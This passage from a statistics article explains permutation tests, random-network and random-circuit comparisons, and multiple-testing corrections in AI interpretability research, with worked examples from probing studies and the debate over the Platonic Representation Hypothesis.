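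How much new prompts help depends on what researchers measure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, and that asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using a planned mix of questions and prompt wordings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. All ten prompts asked for uses of a plastic bottle, so even 12,000 responses are weak evidence about creative tasks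 in general.

The same reasoning applies to claims about models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against analysing 1,000 responses from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, and several models from one company may amount to fewer independent observations because they often share training data and methods. A claim about a training method needs several training runs. Nadaf notes that resampling prompts shows how a result might change with different prompts but not with another training run, and therefore adds the variation between training runs to the intervals for some comparisons.

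## What a permutation test compares the result with

A permutation test shuffles the data to destroy the relation researchers want to test, then compares the real result with results from many shuffled versions. It suits interpretability because there is no simple formula for how much a trained probe's accuracy varies by chance.

Suppose a team trains a probe to tell from a model's activations whether an answer is false. It has 400 independent answers, half of them false, and the probe is right 56% of the time in cross-validation. The test works as follows:

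1. Calculate the statistic from the real data, which here is the accuracy of 56%.
2. Shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the 400 answers.
3. Rerun the whole analysis with the shuffled labels, including the training of the probe, and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled results.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffles with an accuracy of at least 56%.

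If 9 of 999 shuffles reach 56%, then p = 10/1,000 = 0.01. Each rerun has to repeat every choice that depended on the labels. If the team reported the best of 12 layers, it must also pick the best of the 12 for each shuffle, or the real result will have an unfair advantage.

The 1 in the formula stands for the real data. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, their real order is one more random order. Its accuracy is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 accuracies, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

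Many papers leave out the 1 and report b/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010) criticize this practice in genetics in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the mistake raises the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters for a single test. But b/B can be exactly zero, which passes any threshold, however strict. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if none has a real effect. Testing Qwen-Scope's 5 million latents the same way would produce about 5,000 zeros.

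### The smallest possible p-value

The formula cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.001 for 999. In the opening case, where the p-value was 2.5 in 10 billion, a permutation test would almost certainly give 0.001 with 999 shuffles and 0.0001 with 9,999. A team would need about 4 billion shuffles to reach the value from the bell curve. A reported "p < 0.001" may therefore mean only that the team ran about a thousand shuffles and none of them matched the real result.

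*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the SAE latent whose average activation differed most between two groups of inputs, and found a difference of 31.55. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 200 times, the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43, and 95% of the shuffles gave between 0.60 and 3.34. They reported p < 0.005, the lowest value 200 shuffles can give. The p-value would have been the same if the observed difference had been 10, so comparing 31.55 with 1.43 is much more informative.

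Too few shuffles can also make a significant result impossible. If a team tests 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests, it needs at least 239 shuffles before any layer can pass. Borderline results need more shuffles too. When the true p-value is 0.05, the standard error of an estimate from 100 shuffles is about 0.02, so a second set of 100 could easily move the result across the 0.05 threshold. With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error is about 0.002.

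### What has to be exchangeable

The argument about ranks works only if every order of the labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. This is true if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, but not if they are tokens from one response.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof and closed it by requiring the set of shuffles to form a mathematical group. The set must include leaving the data unchanged and a way to undo each shuffle, and doing two shuffles in a row must give another shuffle in the set. The set of all possible orders of the labels meets these conditions.

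With ten true and ten false answers, a "balanced" shuffle puts five of each into both new groups. The real labelling is not balanced, so it can never be one of these shuffles. The shuffled differences tend to be too small, so the test gives too many false positives.

When measurements are paired, a permutation test can randomly flip the signs of the differences instead of shuffling labels. Suppose researchers try two steering vectors on the same ten prompts and record the difference in effect for each prompt. If the vectors are interchangeable, swapping them on one prompt only changes the sign of that difference. Ten prompts allow 1,024 patterns of signs, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below about 0.001, even if the researchers go through every pattern.

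### What a rejection means

A small p-value from a permutation test is evidence that there is some relation, however small. It has the same limits as one from a formula. If Meehl had used permutation tests on his students' answers, he would have found about the same share of significant pairs.

A permutation test can also reject the null hypothesis because of a difference the researchers weren't looking for. Shuffling the labels assumes that the two groups have the same distribution, not just the same average. Suppose 50 answers are false and 950 are true, and a feature has the same average in both groups but twice the standard deviation among the false answers. A permutation test on the difference in averages would reject the null hypothesis about 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The groups do differ in spread, but a team that reported a difference in averages would be wrong.

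Researchers often also report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real result and the average shuffled result. The z-score avoids the floor on the p-value, but it does not measure the strength of a relation. Shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), so a correlation of r has a z-score of r × √(n − 1). For a fixed r, the z-score grows with the sample size, as the t statistic does. All of the results below have the same z-score as the opening case.

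| Examples (n) | z-score against shuffled labels | Correlation (r) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 0.063 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 0.0063 | 0.004% |

### Comparisons other than shuffled labels

Beating shuffled labels doesn't show that a model learned something in training, because a probe on a network with random weights can beat them too, as in the earlier BERT demonstration. To support that claim, researchers need a computational null, which is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism under study.

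*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using these systems the same way as shuffles. Researchers apply their whole method to B null systems, count how many give a result at least as good as the real model's, and put that count into the same formula. The null hypothesis is then that the real model's result comes from the same distribution as the null systems' results. The table shows the main choices.

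| Comparison | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, the way the model splits text into tokens, and the probe | Does training add anything that the probe can use? |
| Reinitialised blocks (some layers get new random weights) | Everything the rest of the model learned | Do the learned weights of those layers contribute? |
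| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoints (saved copies from earlier in training) | Everything the model had learned by then | Did the property develop later in training? |

The comparison has to fit the method. A random rotation turns all activations in the same way around the origin, which spreads information from one neuron over many. This comparison is useful for a claim about single neurons but useless for a standard linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, giving exactly the same accuracy. Every rotated version would tie with the real one, and p would be 1 however much the model had learned.

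For interventions, researchers can compare a direction in the activations with random directions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested a direction meant to represent which answer option a cue had pointed to. It compared this direction with random ones that had the same covariance as the activations, meaning that they varied in the same typical ways, to check whether any ordinary direction would change the output. It also shuffled the answer options in the training data and fitted a new direction, to check whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The shuffled comparison was harder to beat, and it was the one that separated real effects from artefacts, so a team that used only random directions could have been misled.

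SAEs, like probes, can give misleading results on networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found apparently interpretable latents in such networks, even though they had learned nothing. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, unless such scores are rare in random networks.

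Researchers can also use an untrained network to test an AI system that interprets other networks. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude tried to read from a network's weights what task it performed, and its instructions always allowed it to answer that the network was untrained. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it was relying on its prior expectations. The researchers also reordered the hidden units of trained networks without changing the networks' function. Unlike with a null, a correct reading should stay the same under this control.

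### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested three well-known kinds of probing result against computational nulls. Each experiment used ten-fold cross-validation and compared a trained model with 100 randomised versions, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.0099.

For sentiment, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged BERT's activations over each sentence, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the review was positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer was the trained model statistically distinguishable from the networks with random weights. With a threshold of 0.05, this means that at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one.

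A paper that compared the probe only with guessing would have reported a strong and highly significant effect at every layer. Still, this experiment does not rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment from training. The trained model's advantage over the random networks rose clearly in the later layers, and with 1,000 sentences the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 1.4 percentage points. A larger test set might have shown that trend to be significant.

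The second experiment used probes to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common part of speech.

The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and remains after a pass through random layers. For example, "the" is always an article, so a probe that can identify the word can also identify its part of speech. Accuracy above guessing is enough to show that a layer contains the information, but only the gain over the random networks is evidence that the model computed it.

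In the geography experiment, the researchers revisited a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who had used probes to look for signs that language models represent the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m, on the places' names. They randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so the probe explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This was about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers made the information harder to read, lowering R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

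The z-score is 25, even though the paper calls the improvement slight, because the 100 randomised models gave almost identical results. The finding is solid, but the z-score doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The randomised models kept the trained embeddings, so this comparison doesn't count any geography that the model had learned to store in them. A comparison with fully random weights would have counted that as learned too.

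### Circuits compared with random circuits

Circuits need a different comparison because the claim is that one part of a network matters more than other parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed early formal tests of this claim in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treated a model as a graph in which edges connect its components, and a circuit as a subset of the edges. They switched off an edge by replacing its signal with zero or with the signal from a similar prompt with a key detail changed.

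They tested six circuits from earlier work. Two were in small networks that the Tracr compiler had built from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

Three of the tests check for properties of an ideal circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit should do better than the full model on half of the inputs, give or take ten percentage points. In the independence test, once the circuit is switched off, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores. In the minimality test, every edge should matter. To check this, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing each original edge with that of removing an added one.

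| Circuit | Task | Share of inputs where it beats the model | p-value for independence | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Reverse a sequence; calculate the share of one symbol | Identical to the model | 1.000 | Yes |
| Induction | Repeat text that appeared earlier | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| Indirect object | Work out which of two people received something | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-than | Complete a span of years with a later year | 7% | 0.000 | No |
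| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a description of code | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

The Tracr circuits passed every test. All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test, and only the induction circuit passed the independence test. The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, which is inconsistent with an appendix reporting that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones. The researchers could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit with no loss of faithfulness (how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour), and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit with little effect.

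A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test does *not* reject the null hypothesis, so passing is easier with a small dataset. With enough data, almost any imperfect circuit would fail the independence test. The induction dataset had only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit's pass is therefore weaker evidence than the other circuits' failures.

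The independence results also show that a p-value is a poor guide to the strength of a dependence. The measure of dependence, which is zero when two sets of scores are independent, was 0.001 for the induction, indirect object and docstring circuits, although one of them passed the test and two failed. For the greater-than circuit, both the measure and the p-value rounded to 0.000. A p-value of zero is impossible, and the researchers got one because they calculated b/B without adding 1. The measure depends on the scale of the scores, so comparisons between circuits are only rough.

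Two tests that are more flexible compare a circuit with 100 random ones. In the sufficiency test, the circuit has to be more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits. To show this at the 0.05 level, it must beat at least 96 of the 100. Larger random circuits make the test harder because they are more likely to contain the whole circuit being tested. The indirect object and greater-than circuits still passed when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits passed when they had 30%.

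The other flexible test measures whether switching off the circuit does more damage than switching off a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came only from edges outside the candidate circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, switching off the entire model did less damage than switching off the circuit alone when the researchers substituted signals from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

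The discovered circuits were much better than random parts of a network and much worse than ideal circuits. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could have made the same circuit look like a success or a failure, depending on which one it reported.

The range of the random results can be as informative as the test. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The researchers compared a circuit of six attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input, with 200 random sets of six heads. Some random sets had an AUROC above 0.93 and others fell below 0.65. The circuit was better than a typical random set but not uniquely good. Because the random results were so spread out, the researchers reported the circuit's percentile rather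 than a p-value calculated from a z-score. They favor this circuit over other good sets partly because it has a clear interpretation, which a comparison of AUROC can't test.

### How high a bar random networks set

An obvious objection is that any trained network should beat a random one. Training changes nearly everything about a network's activations, so with enough data a test will almost certainly find some difference from random networks. A significant result would then show only that training changed the network, not that the network contains the proposed mechanism.

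*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes the point and calls the correction of such artefacts "a low bar". The sentiment experiment suggests that the test is still worth running, because a standard probing result failed it. The test also takes little compute, since researchers don't need to retrain the model and 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048, provided that none of them matches the real result.

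One stricter test is to compare the model with another trained model. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured how well the activations of small language models predict human brain responses to language. It used random networks to check whether training helped at all. Its main question was whether the content of the training data mattered, so it compared models trained on simple stories with models trained on code. Both kinds were trained and evaluated the same way, so a difference between them is much harder to attribute to training in general.

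*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies mainly that tests against random networks are only a first step, because several incompatible explanations can all pass them. In the paper's tiny example, a network receives an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's output perfectly. All three circuits would easily beat a random network, and neither more data nor a preference for smaller circuits would settle which of the two smaller ones is correct.

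Interventions can show which circuit is correct. If researchers force A to be 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. If researchers have tried only the original test, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates, and finding them is still an open problem.

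## Searching many layers, features and models for an effect

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the dead salmon scan mentioned earlier, in which the researchers asked the fish to judge the emotions of people in photographs. The scan covered 8,064 voxels, the small blocks of space in which a scanner measures a signal. The researchers tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

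At a threshold of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 voxels would appear significant by chance. Standard preprocessing also blends each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to form clusters, which look more like real brain activity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

Many studies of living brains did not make this correction at the time. In the longer journal version of their report, Bennett and colleagues found corrections in 193 of 260 scanning studies that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, and in only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41% of 241 studies reported no formal correction. People often cite the salmon study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. According to *Go Figure*,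 an article on how neuroscientists present their images, this is a misreading, and the study's only figure contributes to it by showing only the uncorrected results.

Interpretability teams often run even more tests. If a team tests 10,000 SAE latents at a threshold of 0.05 and none of them is related to the label, it should expect 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 false positives. With only 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is above 50%. The average of 500 holds even if the latents are correlated, but correlated latents tend to pass or fail together, so the count of false positives varies more between datasets.

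### Three ways to correct for many tests

Suppose a team tests ten latents and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Without a correction, six are below 0.05 and count as significant. The table shows the threshold for each p-value under three common procedures.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005, pass | 0.0050, pass | 0.005, pass |
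| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005, fail | 0.0056, pass | 0.010, pass |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005, fail | 0.0063, fail | 0.015, pass |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005, fail | 0.0071, fail | 0.020, pass |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005, fail | 0.0083, fail | 0.025, pass |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005, fail | 0.010, fail | 0.030, fail |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.005, fail | 0.013, fail | 0.035, fail |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.005, fail | 0.017, fail | 0.040, fail |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.005, fail | 0.025, fail | 0.045, fail |
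| 10 | 0.91 | 0.005, fail | 0.050, fail | 0.050, fail |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each latent here needs p ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005. This limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. Each unrelated latent has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is at most 5%, whether or not they are correlated with each other.

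Holm's procedure tests the latents in order, starting with the smallest p-value. With ten latents, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds every effect that Bonferroni finds. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that seven of the ten latents are unrelated to the label. When the procedure reaches the first of these seven, at most the three related latents have passed, so the threshold is at most 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven has a p-value below 0.05/7 is at most 5%.

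The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results that pass. At a cut-off of 0.024, ten unrelated latents would produce about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives. Five latents pass that cut-off, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. The procedure keeps the largest set for which this estimate is at most 5%, so the fourth latent passes even though its p-value is above its own limit. The 5% is an average over many studies, so one study's list can contain a much larger share of false positives.

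The procedure works for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation between them. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli developed a stricter version that works for any kind of dependence. With 10,000 tests, their version makes every limit about ten times smaller.

A multiple-testing correction accounts only for the tests that researchers count. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* therefore recommends that researchers state how large their multiple-testing problem is and how they dealt with it. If an interpretability team searches 30 layers of 10,000 latents each but corrects for only one layer, its threshold is 30 times too lenient.

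### Trivial correlations survive correction

With a large sample, tiny effects can pass even a strict Bonferroni correction. For 10,000 tests, the threshold is p ≤ 0.000005, which a result meets if it is 4.6 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 examples, that is a correlation of about 0.014, so the opening correlation of 0.02 would pass easily. The next table gives the weakest correlation that passes for several sample sizes, with about 5 million tests representing all of Qwen-Scope's latents.

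| Examples | 1 test | 10,000 tests | 5 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0046 | 0.0057 |

Correcting for 5 million tests instead of 10,000 raises the smallest effect that reaches significance by only about a quarter, while using a hundred times as many examples lowers it tenfold. Correcting for multiple tests therefore does little to offset a large sample.

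Shared causes such as topic and word rarity make this worse. Suppose they give 10,000 latents weak true correlations with false answers, distributed in a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 1,000 examples, about one latent would pass Bonferroni. With 100,000 examples, about 4,800 would pass Bonferroni and about 7,400 would pass Benjamini-Hochberg. Both procedures would be working correctly, since nearly all of these correlations are real. To exclude correlations too small to matter, the team has to test against the smallest correlation it would care about instead of against zero.

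### Choosing the best layer or feature

Researchers often report only the best result of a search, such as the layer where a probe is most accurate or the pair of layers where two models are most alike. The highest of many scores is usually well above average even if the scores differ only by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate how much this can inflate a score. Suppose chance scores have an average of μ and a typical spread of σ, and the probability that one score exceeds the average by t or more is at most e^(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of M scores does so is then at most M times as large. This bound falls below 1 once t exceeds σ√(2 ln M), so the highest score is unlikely to be much further above the average than that. The average highest score is therefore at most

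μ + C × σ × √(ln M)

where C is a constant. For scores that follow a bell curve, C can be √2.

| Number of scores (M) | Average highest score for independent scores, in standard deviations above the mean | √(2 ln M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

With 1,000 examples, the strongest positive correlation among 10,000 unrelated latents would be about 0.12 on average. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so if the pairs were independent, the best one would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the chance average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this inflation, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score high by chance.

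A permutation test corrects for this search if it repeats the selection in every shuffle, as in the earlier example of a probe's best layer. For example, researchers comparing a vision model with a language model can shuffle which caption belongs to which image, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and record only the highest score among all pairs of layers.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described this method, known as maxT, in 1993. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers, so the shuffled maxima reflect how many effectively independent comparisons there are. Gröger and colleagues tested the method on artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. The uncorrected highest score was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. The maxT correction removed this difference, but correcting each pair of layers separately and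 then picking the best pair did not.

They also turn the result into a calibrated score. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the score is (observed − c)/(1 − c), or zero if that is negative, where c is a threshold that at most 5% of shuffled maxima exceed.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

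Their main test comparing vision and language models used 1,024 Wikipedia images, which they gave to the vision models, and the images' captions, which they gave to the language models. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest activations in the vision model and the ten other captions with the closest activations to its own caption in the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match, for the pair of layers with the highest score. Language models that predicted text better tended to overlap more with vision models.

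However, Huh and colleagues pointed out that the scores reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, which means that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. They left open whether this reflected strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment "with major differences left to explain".

Chance would give an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is about 16 times chance. Picking the best layers explains almost none of the difference, because chance scores vary by only about 0.001 with 1,024 images. Even the best of 1,000 layer pairs would score only a few thousandths above chance.

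Huh and colleagues first tried another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. It showed only "a very weak trend". They preferred to compare nearest neighbours, partly because CKA also counts how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They disclosed this choice and published results for several other measures.

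#### Recalibrating 204 pairs of models

Besides the choice of layers, the number of dimensions can also inflate CKA scores. Two unrelated sets of activations can score well above zero if they have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average score for shuffled pairs as √(D₁ × D₂)/(n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ measure how many dimensions each model effectively uses and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this average is about 0.10 if each model has 100 effective dimensions and about 0.29 if each has 300. Larger models often have both more dimensions and more layers, so their scores can rise without any real convergence.

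Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the comparison for all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one set of activations to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
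| Neighbourhood overlap | Which inputs are nearest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They concluded that model size accounted for most of the evidence of convergence in overall structure, but that models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours. They named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

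These correlations measure how consistently a score rises with capability, not how high it gets. A score that rises only from 0.10 to 0.16 could still have a correlation near 1 with capability. The correlation of 0.45 is weaker than before but not zero. The 204 pairs reuse the same 29 models, so they provide much less evidence than 204 independent pairs would.

#### The replies of September and October 2026

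*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the recalibration had changed two things at once. Neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore added a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share.

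After calibration, both neighbourhood overlap and tree overlap were significant in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the distance involved differed between the two models. Under their third-strictest setting, where a 10% difference in distance removes practically all credit, the average local score fell to 5.8% of its original value. All 204 pairs were still significant, so the number of significant pairs did not reflect the drop in effect size.

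You et al. concluded that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. The global part of this conclusion is doubtful because it relies on the overlap between models' minimum spanning trees, which mostly reflects nearest neighbours. Shi, Han et al. replied in October that such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but there was no clear evidence that this matching increased with model size.

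They also found a problem with recalibrating CKA. The chance score differs between layers, and the layer with the largest number of effective dimensions largely determines the highest shuffled score, even if the real similarity peaks in another layer. Suppose a small model has a highest score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger model has a highest score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.25. The larger model has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is only 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the small model.

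Shi, Han and colleagues saw this in real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the rank correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. The correlation disappeared or weakened sharply in two other families, but stayed at about 0.9 in a fourth, Pythia. When they used a fixed layer (the middle or the last) and prepared the activations in the original way, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. Two families had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be significant.

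Shuffling and repeating the selection is still a valid test of whether two models are related at all. The calibrated score is less reliable for comparing similarity across pairs of models, because its zero point depends on the models' dimensions. It is therefore still unclear whether overall structure converges, but the trend in neighbourhood overlap remains after calibration in both analyses.

#### How much similarity there is

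A trend that survives calibration can still reflect only slight similarity. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 images as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The chance level also fell, to less than one in a million, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, but it still means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matches. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

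Part of this fall occurs because the test gets stricter as the collection grows. The ten nearest of 15 million images are much more alike than the ten nearest of 1,024, so a match requires finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. But strictness doesn't explain the whole fall, because overlap between models of the same kind falls much less. When Shi, Han and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap fell fastest for vision models paired with language models, more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

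*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more useful reference points than chance. On the Wikipedia images, the best overlap between one recent vision model and one language model was 0.143, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. With cleaner, more descriptive captions, some pairs of vision and language models exceeded 0.3, scoring higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text parts had been trained together to match. The low scores of 2024 were therefore partly due to poor captions, but scores are still much lower than for two models of the same kind.

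The choice of captions may also affect the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and MMLU performance was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long captions written by people. Calibration did not change the second figure. With only 21 models, the 95% intervals are about 0.03 to 0.74 for the first correlation and 0.32 to 0.85 for the second, so the difference between the captions is uncertain.

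### Whether strict correction hides real effects

The main objection to correcting for thousands of tests is that it also removes real findings, which can be dangerous if one of them is a hazard. Bennett and colleagues accept this objection to the Bonferroni correction. Neighbouring voxels carry much of the same information, so dividing the significance threshold by the total number of voxels makes it stricter than necessary. The same is true of neighbouring layers and of latents that respond to similar text.

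Suppose 500 of 10,000 latents have a true correlation of 0.11 with false answers and the other 9,500 have none. With 1,000 independent examples, the procedures would give roughly these results:

| Procedure | Real latents found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 470 | 475 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 320 | 16 |
| Bonferroni | 70 | almost always none |

The Bonferroni correction misses 430 of the 500 real latents. Controlling the false discovery rate recovers most of them but lets in a few false positives, which is usually acceptable if the list is only a starting point for further work. It is less helpful when a paper makes a claim about one particular latent, because it only limits the expected proportion of false positives across the whole list.

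When examples are easy to obtain, a larger sample also solves most of the problem. With 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, a test with Bonferroni correction would detect about 99% of the latents that have a real effect. The objection is stronger for small datasets and for interventions that need a separate run of the model for each latent.

In those cases, researchers can search with a lenient threshold and confirm the results on data not used in the search. Bennett and colleagues describe a version for brain scans, in which researchers use half of the data to select a region and the other half to test it. An interpretability team could use correlations to reduce 10,000 latents to the 336 in the second row of the table, and then ablate only those on new prompts. The correction for the second step would divide the significance threshold by 336 instead of 10,000.

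Held-out data also give a less biased estimate of the effect. To pass Bonferroni with 1,000 examples, a latent needs an observed correlation of at least 0.14, so all 70 latents in the last row have observed correlations above their true correlation of 0.11. In a new sample, their correlations would average 0.11.

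## Choices the analyst makes

Few researchers who correct for multiple tests count the metric they tried and dropped, or the rule for excluding bad answers that they would have changed if the first result had looked odd. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). Each choice may be defensible by itself, but together they give researchers many chances to reach p ≤ 0.05.

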